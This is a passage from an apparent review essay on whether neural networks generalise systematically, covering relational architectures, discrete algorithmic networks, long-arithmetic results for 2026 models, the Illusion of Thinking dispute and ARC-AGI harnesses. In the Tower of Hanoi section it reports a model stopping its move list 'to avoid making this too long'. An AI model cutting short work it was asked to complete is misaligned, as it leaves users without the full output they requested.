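Six neural networks trained on the same data had an error of 4.43 on these points and 4.21 on the others, although the function's values stay between −1 and 1. Two common warning signs were also misleading, because the points whose answers the data determined lay further from the training data on average and the six networks disagreed about them more.

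The experiment shows that distance from the data is a poor measure of whether a question has an answer. But the 56.3 per cent is hard to interpret. If the formula is trusted, it answers every test point. Without it, there is little reason to believe that the function repeats, since the training data cover only 61 per cent of one period. The search also needed sine among its operations. When Rocha and colleagues removed sine, the search returned a wrong formula, although that formula's error on the training data was much larger, which showed that something was missing.

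### Circularity and degrees

Rocha and colleagues count a system as structurally equivalent only if its correctness on every input follows from how it is built, which someone can inspect in advance. If the criterion required only correctness on every input, it would be circular, because that is what perfect generalisation means.

But a system can be right on an unfamiliar input without being equivalent to the true process. An addition program that never passes on a carry from a column whose digits add up to 9 still works out 1847 + 365 correctly. The criterion is therefore plausible only as a claim about reliable success on all inputs, and then it is close to a definition. The rule about paths is more informative because it can be used to predict from a system's design which changes will cause errors.

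Some outside evidence supports the distinction between executing a rule and predicting an answer. Rocha and colleagues cite a study in which Li and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture on ARC-style puzzles. The model that wrote a program and ran it did better at precise calculation and at combining several concepts. The model that predicted the answer directly did better on puzzles that depended on less precise visual concepts.

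The criterion is pass or fail. A looped transformer that adds 99.1 per cent of 100-digit pairs correctly fails it, and so does the 2022 transformer that got 13 per cent of its test sums right. Some networks seem to have the right procedure but carry it out imprecisely, as the transformer for nested brackets did.

For such networks it is more useful to ask how their errors grow. Rocha and colleagues derive an upper limit for a chain of n steps:

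total error ≤ Σ_k ε_k · L_(k+1) · L_(k+2) · … · L_n

Here ε_k is the error that step k adds, and L_j is the largest factor by which step j can magnify an error it receives. Suppose there are 20 steps and each adds an error of 0.0001. The total error can reach about 105 if every step can double earlier errors, but it cannot exceed 0.002 if no step magnifies them. An approximate component can be harmless if the system converts each result into a symbol before using it again, as with a scratchpad.

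### Variables and Marcus's example

A rule such as "the output equals the input" applies to any value because it contains a variable. Applying the rule to a particular value is called variable binding. In the 1990s, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used this rule, the identity function, to argue that common neural networks learn something else. He trained networks to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, so the last digit was always 0:

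1010 → 1010
0100 → 0100
1110 → 1110

People who see these examples usually expect 1111 to give 1111. The networks tended to answer 1110.

This happened because gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input that passes through it. The last input was always 0, so the weights leading from it never changed. The last output also had to be 0 in every example, so the network learned to produce 0 there regardless of the input. Learning to copy the other digits did not help, because each output had its own weights. A network that applied one copying rule to every digit would have answered 1111, but its designer would have had to build in the fact that all the digits follow the same rule.

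The same difficulty arises with people, words or objects when a network stores a separate list of learned numbers for each one. It has no such list for someone new, so it cannot apply the grandparent rule to them. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim to networks of this kind, because other designs can bind variables. One is the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), which keeps image representations in a separate memory. The part that learns the rule receives only labels for the entries and measures of how well they match, and ESBN applies learned rules to new images almost perfectly.

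### Networks that see only comparisons

Kerg and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, reduced this idea to a very simple network called CoRelNet. It converts each object in a sequence into a list of numbers and calculates how similar every pair is. Only the table of similarities goes on to an MLP, which gives the answer. For a sequence with the pattern ABA, the table is roughly

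1 0 1
0 1 0
1 0 1

The table is the same whether A and B are a triangle and a square or two shapes the network has never seen, so the MLP receives familiar inputs even when the objects are new.

Kerg and colleagues trained several architectures on images of one set of shapes and tested them on images of other sets. The table gives percentage accuracy on one of the new sets, averaged over ten seeds. The last task has four possible answers and the others have two.

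| Task | CoRelNet | ESBN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two objects the same? | 94.7 | 60.9 | 96.3 |
| Do two rows follow the same pattern? | 97.7 | 81.1 | 50.3 |
| Is the darker object on the left? | 99.2 | 49.9 | 96.0 |
| Do two objects share a colour, a shape, both or neither? | 47.2 | 31.2 | 89.1 |

CoRelNet had by far the largest advantage over the transformer on the row patterns, where the answer depends entirely on which objects are equal. It did badly on colour and shape, probably because a single similarity score cannot show which of the two properties differs. The transformer receives the objects themselves, so it can use both properties.

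CoRelNet measures the similarity of two objects by multiplying the lists of numbers that represent them entry by entry and adding the results, which treats both objects alike. Kerg and colleagues also tried a more flexible version that first transforms each object with its own learned matrix. This version would match the original measure if the two matrices were equal, but training did not make them equal, and accuracy on new objects fell. On four basic tasks, the part that converts images into numbers worked even with random, untrained weights, so the built-in comparison was providing much of the ability to handle new objects.

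The design also has limits. Accuracy fell when the images had irrelevant background colours, and when Kerg and colleagues removed two related patterns, ABAA and ABAB, from the training data. *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* (2023) reports that CoRelNet could not generalise on a task that was based on the card game Set and required relations between more than two objects. The only network that generalised on this task was one designed to build larger relations out of smaller ones.

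Comparisons can also be learned. According to *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023), the Relation Net uses an MLP to compare each pair of objects. This is more flexible, but it also lets the network use details of the objects that are irrelevant to the rule.

### Modules and reuse

A network that has learned to add in one place should ideally use the same parameters to add elsewhere. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested whether this happens in networks not specially designed for it. The networks received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. All the numbers came from the same distribution, so one adding module could have computed both sums.

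After training, Csordás and colleagues froze the weights, searched for those needed to compute a + b, removed them and tested what remained. An LSTM still got c + d right every time, but its accuracy on a + b fell to 2 per cent. An MLP scored 94 per cent on c + d and 20 per cent on a + b. The networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate places, even when they received only one pair at a time and could have used the same weights for both.

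Different operations did lead to some specialisation. In networks that could either add or multiply, the two operations shared few weights in the middle layers, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

Csordás and colleagues found a similar lack of reuse on SCAN. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on commands of every kind, including combinations such as "jump twice". They then kept only the weights the networks needed for a set of commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself. This removed weights needed to combine "jump" with other words, so the networks were not using one general rule for all the verbs.

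Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in routing. To reuse an adder, a network must deliver c and d to it in the same form as a and b, and send the result to a different place. In an ordinary network, the weights that move information also change it. In modular networks, such as those Kirsch, Kunze and Barber proposed in 2018, the designers supply a mechanism for choosing which module processes an input, and training determines what each module does.

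### A network with discrete states

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, went further and designed a network that can carry out an algorithm without any accumulation of small errors. It works on graphs in repeated steps:

1. Every node and edge is in one of a fixed number of states, such as "visited" or "not visited".
2. Each node selects exactly one neighbour, or itself, and receives its message. Unlike ordinary attention, this selection does not become blurred in larger graphs.
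3. The new state depends only on the old state and the message.
4. Numbers such as edge lengths are kept apart from the states. They can influence a selection only by showing which edge has the smallest or largest value.
5. The network can keep a number, increase it by one, or send it along an edge and add it to others.

For shortest paths, for example, the network only has to learn when to add two distances, not how to add them accurately.

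Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained this network on graphs of at most 16 nodes and supplied every intermediate step. The table shows its results on graphs of 1,600 nodes, averaged over five seeds, alongside those of an earlier design, the Pointer Graph Network. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Earlier design: nodes right | Earlier design: whole graphs right | Discrete network: whole graphs right |
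|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.5 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Depth-first search | 23.1 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Shortest paths | 84.5 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Prim (cheapest connecting tree) | 66.8 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Independent set (no two nodes joined) | 98.9 | 5.2 | 100 |

Without the discrete states, the network did no better than earlier ones. The states also made it possible to verify the network, because there are only finitely many combinations of states and messages. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked that each combination led to the right new state, and that the selection mechanism worked as intended for every pair of states. Since a larger graph contains no new combinations, these checks, unlike tests on sample graphs, guarantee that the network follows the algorithm on graphs of any size.

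This result clarifies the criterion of Rocha and colleagues. Every answer depends on transitions that come from fitted weights, yet the network is structurally equivalent to the algorithm, because each fitted part can receive only a finite number of inputs and is right on all of them. Fitted components are therefore a risk only when they can receive inputs nobody has checked.

To get this guarantee, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova had to provide the intermediate steps and the number of steps to run, and they chose tasks that suited the design. In its current form, the network cannot carry out some of the other algorithms in the CLRS benchmark one step at a time. When they trained it on breadth-first search without intermediate steps, it never achieved a perfect validation score. The best versions used their states to record how far each node was from the start, and failed at distances greater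 than the number of states.

Breadth-first search needs only two node states and two edge states. A network limited to so few states could not count distances, so if it passed a sufficiently varied validation test, it would also work on larger graphs. Using as few states as possible is a preference for short descriptions.

### Who solved the task

All these successes depended on people's knowledge of the task, and Fujisawa and Kanai count such help as partly solving it. They also say that a strong bias makes one task easier to learn but is less useful for others. François Chollet, whom they cite, raised a similar concern in 2019 about knowledge that developers build in for a particular task. Rocha and colleagues add that such knowledge does not accumulate. A network with built-in rotational symmetry is no closer to discovering that gravity weakens with the square of distance, and making the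 network larger improves only its fitted part.

Fujisawa and Kanai, like Rocha and colleagues, accept that every learner needs some bias. Rocha and colleagues argue that others can at least read and dispute a list of permitted operations, whereas an ordinary network's bias is spread over many design choices.

György and colleagues show why a lack of bias is a problem. In the example of the two 20-bit numbers, swapping the numbers in every pair and also swapping the answers "yes" and "no" turns the rule "at least as large" into "larger". An MLP with random starting weights has no built-in bias between left and right or between "yes" and "no", so nothing favours either rule until the training data include two equal numbers. At the other extreme, a learner that always applies "at least as large" needs no data but cannot learn any other rule.

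Well-chosen examples can replace some of the bias. György and colleagues prove that 82 examples are enough to teach this rule to a learner that places the boundary between the two answers as far as possible from the nearest examples. But the teacher has to know both the rule and how the learner works, so the knowledge is still needed and is built into the data instead of the architecture.

Someone always supplies part of the solution, so stating which part is more informative than arguing about whether a system "really" learned the task.

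| System | Supplied by people | Learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| CoRelNet | A comparison of every pair of objects | Which patterns of similarity lead to which answer |
| Discrete network | States, operations on numbers, intermediate steps and their number | Which state follows which, and when to use each operation |
| Search for sin(x² + y²) | A set of operations that includes sine | The formula |

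By this account, the discrete network's perfect scores are strong evidence that training can produce exact transitions, but no evidence that a network can discover an algorithm. CoRelNet's rules were much simpler, but it had to find them from answers alone.

A bias broad enough for many tasks would have to leave out facts specific to any one of them. The designs in this section suggest some candidates: applying the same operation in different places, keeping a rule separate from the objects it applies to, converting intermediate results into symbols, and preferring few states. None is specific to addition or shortest paths, but each would help with both. They can still be wrong for a task, and *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) warns that a mismatched bias can lower performance by constraining the learner too much. CoRelNet's single similarity score had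 this effect with colour and shape.

Dividing a task into stages is another broad bias, and it can reduce the number of candidate programs a learner must consider. If a program has S stages of L instructions each, chosen from V possible instructions, searching for the whole program at once means considering V^(S·L) candidates. Searching for each stage separately reduces this to S · V^L. With ten possible instructions and four stages of three instructions, the number falls from a trillion to 4,000. This reduction is available only if the learner can check each stage separately, which requires knowing what the intermediate results should be.

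The best test of such a bias would be to fix a design and then try it on tasks its designers had not seen. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova came closer to this by training one network to carry out all their algorithms, again with perfect scores. But they had selected the algorithms in advance, and the network received the intermediate steps of each one.

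## What large pretrained models change

In 2022, even the largest language models were unreliable at exact calculation. Fujisawa and Kanai pointed to Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens of text, but solved only 58 per cent of the school word problems in the GSM8K benchmark. They concluded that more parameters and data would not be enough for systematic extrapolation, which needed new architectures or inductive biases.

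Dziri and colleagues were also pessimistic in *Faith and Fate* (2023), which studied multi-digit multiplication and puzzles with many dependent steps. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) cites their work as an example of the argument that small errors at each step make failure on long problems inevitable, however large the model.

### Long arithmetic in 2026

The table breaks down some of Mohsenvand's results on long sums and products by length, as the number of right answers out of 20.

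| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 10 digits | Products, 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem, or about 33 for each column of a 1,000-digit sum. Qwen3.5-27B reached this limit in 93 of its 99 failures, and Gemini 4 Argon in 9 of its 13. A higher limit might have turned some of these into successes. But all seven errors by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete answers, well within the limit, that had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. These answers looked just like correct ones, so a user would have had no warning.

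GPT-6.1 Sol added 28,800 columns of digits and got three sums wrong, or one for every 9,600 columns. If an error is equally likely in every column, the model would get about 35 per cent of 10,000-digit sums right. Three errors are too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation shows how a model can be almost perfect on this test and still be unreliable on much longer sums.

So far, this fits the prediction that more data would only raise the length at which a network fails, though that length has risen from about 20 digits for GPT-NeoX to several hundred. It is unclear how much of the gain came from size and data, because developers now also train models to write long working before they answer. Size does seem to help within one family of models. Qwen3.5-27B solved 121 of the 220 problems, while the 0.8-billion-parameter version solved 23 without written working and 3 with it.

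Exact arithmetic does not require a large model, though. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* reports a 321-parameter network that multiplied without error at up to 683 times its training length.

Tests that forbid written working measure something different from tests that allow it. *Think Fast* (2026) sets such tests for leading models, including arithmetic with two to five terms, and rates each problem by the time a skilled person would need to solve it mentally. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated those times for the arithmetic problems, so these ratings depend on a model's judgement.

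### Limits that survive pretraining

Pretraining might also remove the limits found in small transformers trained from scratch on a single task. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Born a Transformer* using copying and retrieval tasks. An extended form of C-RASP predicts which versions of these tasks a transformer can generalise to longer inputs.

Suppose the input is *b a c a d* and the task is to name the symbol after *a*. A program exists for finding the symbol after the first *a* (here *c*), but not for finding the symbol after the last *a* (here *d*). A program for copying a string exists only if no symbol in the string is repeated. The theory doesn't distinguish between directions, so finding the symbol before *a* should be as easy as finding the one after it.

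Veitsman and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on strings of 10 to 50 symbols, with a few solved examples in the prompt. The results differed from the theory in both directions. The models copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly, although no program exists for this task. They were poor at finding the symbol after the first occurrence of a given symbol, even though a program can do this. They were also better at looking forwards than backwards, even when the prompt contained no written instructions.

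The researchers traced this preference for forward over backward copying to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy the symbol after it. Heads that copy the symbol before it were weaker. Removing the induction heads ruined forward copying but hardly affected backward copying.

The predicted difficulty with repeated symbols returned on longer inputs. When models copied paragraphs of about 500 tokens of random mock Latin, almost all their errors began at tokens that were followed by different tokens in different places.

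Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 symbols and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 symbols. The model made no errors on the six tasks that have a program, but made some on each of the four that don't. The difference between directions largely disappeared.

Veitsman and colleagues conclude that pretraining strengthens some abilities but cannot remove the architecture's limits. The fine-tuning results support this, but only for one fairly small model. Larger models have been trained on much longer inputs, so the same limits may appear only at lengths that rarely matter in practice. The researchers leave this possibility open.

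### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The Tower of Hanoi tests whether a model can follow a procedure for many steps. The player must move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare. A larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target, and then the n − 1 on top of it. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.

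In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time. At seven or eight disks, the reasoning models began to fail, and their accuracy soon fell to zero. As they approached this point, they also wrote out less reasoning, although they had room for more. The researchers thought this suggested a fundamental limit on reasoning.

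Lawsen replied that the experiments had measured other things. One objection was about the length of the answers. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Lawsen acknowledges that this limit does not explain failures at eight disks and suggests that the models cut their lists short before reaching it. When someone else repeated the experiment, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

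The models' first mistakes count against this explanation. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, whereas a list that merely stopped early would contain no wrong moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the puzzle for ten, because the top ten disks have to go to the target peg first. A model that followed this procedure reliably would have written the same opening moves both times.

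Randomness in how models choose their next token does not explain the failures either. At eight disks, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of attempts with this randomness switched on and failed completely with it off.

Lawsen was right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that seats three, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. They have since limited the analysis to smaller cases and report that most models failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They suggest that larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

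The correction removes the impossible puzzles but does not change the main finding that these models could not carry out long solutions that would have fitted in their answers. It is less clear whether this is a limit on reasoning in general, since carrying out long solutions is only one part of reasoning.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which returns to the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, reports that models had particular trouble producing the full solution in one pass. Dividing the work helps considerably. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that MAKER, a system that works this way, completed a task of more than a million steps without an error. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, for example, takes 1,048,575 moves.

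Even at 99.99 per cent accuracy per move, and with independent errors, a model working alone would have less than a 1 in 10^45 chance of getting every move right. Tests of single steps would hardly reveal errors this rare, so studies such as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) directly measure execution over many steps.

Voting can make such errors much rarer. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, and a program takes the majority answer from five independent attempts at each move. The majority is then wrong about once in 100 million moves, so the chance of completing all 1,048,575 is about 99 per cent. If the attempts tend to make the same mistake, the gain is much smaller.

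*LEAD* (2026) describes another method, atomic decomposition, in which the model receives only the current state of the puzzle and returns one move and the next state. Mistakes in the earlier working can no longer distract it, and the last step looks much like the first. But the model also lacks the record it would need to detect an earlier error. A program outside the model has to pass the state from one step to the next, so whoever designed that program deserves part of the credit for the success.

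### ARC as a record of change

The ARC grid puzzles, which Fujisawa and Kanai give as an example of a logical task, test whether a solver can infer an unfamiliar rule. On ARC-AGI-2, their harder successor, the organisation ARC Prize recorded 3.0 per cent for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 and 92.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. OpenAI itself reports 95.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize, the winner of the 2025 competition, where cost matters, scored 24 per cent on the private test set at $0.20 per task.

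ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover by experiment what each action does and what the goal is. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses used to test GPT-6 Astra. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

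| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the better memory, Astra did well at every level of effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent, still a very large improvement. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that two similar settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

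Neither harness tells the model the rules of a game, so Astra had to work them out. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. This is strong evidence that such models are not limited to applying rules they have seen many times, and it partly answers Fujisawa and Kanai's complaint that large networks need far too many examples.

The result is less helpful for explaining how Astra plays. Astra recorded objects, rules and plans in its visible notes using a compact notation, such as "extend8 to3" for lengthening a mechanism in a game. But the Provider Adapter also preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, so what determined a move may be missing from the notes.

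### What a high score leaves open

ARC tests whether a solver can apply a new rule to a grid or game of limited size, whereas long addition tests whether it can apply a familiar rule to numbers of any length. A high score on ARC therefore does not show that a model can carry out a procedure for any number of steps. ARC Prize itself stresses that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence.

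Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what these models were trained on, which makes their scores harder to interpret. Shojaee and colleagues found that models scored lower on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although people scored higher on the 2025 edition. This may be because the older problems had leaked into the training data.

Memorised answers cannot explain a model's success on random 1,000-digit sums, because there are far too many possible sums. But the training data may contain worked additions of similar length. Unless we know how long the longest of these was, we cannot tell whether a right answer shows length generalisation.

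No amount of testing can settle whether a chain of thought will stay correct at every length. Mohsenvand proves this, with the help of the proof-checking program Lean, by constructing a network for any given set of tests that passes them all and fails on a longer input. The network looks up the right answer in a table, but a single attention head also adds to the score of a wrong answer:

push towards the wrong answer = 4Rk / (3M + 5 + n)

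Here R is the lead of the right answer, M is the length of the longest test, n is the length of the current text and k is the number of input symbols in it. Suppose the longest test has 100 symbols and half of the text is input symbols. At length 100, the push is 200/405 of R, or about half, so the network gives the right answer. Beyond length 305, the push exceeds R and the network gives the wrong answer.

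This network is artificial, so the proof does not imply that any particular language model will fail. But it shows that test results alone cannot establish that a model will succeed at all lengths.

Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, avoids the problem by limiting the model's input. At each step, a small pretrained model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, receives only three cells of a written calculation. It outputs a digit, a carry where needed and the next operation, and ordinary code writes these down and moves to the next cells. There are only 2,446 possible inputs. The model handled 12 of them correctly before special training and all of them after it.

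Checking every view took 3.5 minutes on a laptop. If the surrounding code is correct, the check guarantees right answers at any length on that hardware, much as the finite check did for Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete network. The drawback is again that people supplied the procedures.

### Reading a description of the rule

Pretrained models also change the original problem because they can use a description of the task. The instruction "add these numbers" distinguishes addition from quus, which examples alone cannot do. Fujisawa and Kanai proposed giving networks such a "task description" alongside the examples. They suggested that handling any input the description covers might then count as interpolation, even if the input is far outside the training data. A single task has too few descriptions to train an ordinary network, but they thought large language models might be able to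 interpret the descriptions and carry out the algorithm.

This is now the normal way to use a language model. The model still needs an inductive bias, because it has to interpret the words. It learned to do so during pretraining, when it saw "add" in a huge number of contexts.

A model may be unable to follow a rule even when the prompt states it. Shojaee and colleagues included the complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same number of disks. Since the models might already have known this famous algorithm, the researchers repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which two groups of counters swap places. The version with four counters on each side takes only 24 moves. Providing the algorithm again made no meaningful difference, so the obstacle for these models was carrying out the steps.

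### Writing a program

A model that cannot carry out the steps reliably may still be able to write a program that does. Lawsen asked several models from 2025 for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They wrote one with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the moves would take more than 300,000. Lawsen ran too few trials to measure the accuracy precisely, but the contrast with the earlier failures is clear.

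Lawsen concludes that the models understood the solution and that the original test mostly measured whether they would write it out in full. Shojaee and colleagues object that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a correct program is weak evidence of reasoning. Both can be right, because a correct program shows that a model can produce the general rule, which a list of moves for eight disks would not, but it doesn't show that the model could have discovered the rule or carried it out.

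GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of discovery, because the games were new. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a pathfinding program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize notes that the human players had no such tools, so these results reflect the combined performance of the model and its programs.

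Running a program makes the calculation exact, but the answer can still be wrong if the model translates the question into the wrong calculation or misuses the result. Mohsenvand trained a version of Sketchpad's model to choose when to call the exact procedures. It wrote the right calculation for 98.3 per cent of expressions embedded in text, 96.7 per cent of equations and 92.8 per cent of word problems. It solved 49.1 per cent of the GSM8K problems not used during development, while the original model solved 54.9 per cent, so exact arithmetic did not make up for weaker reasoning about the problems.

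These errors are easier to locate than errors inside a network. If a question asks for the price of five tickets at £12 and the program computes 4 × 12, a reader can see that the 4 should be 5 and correct it. But the program does not show why the model wrote 4.
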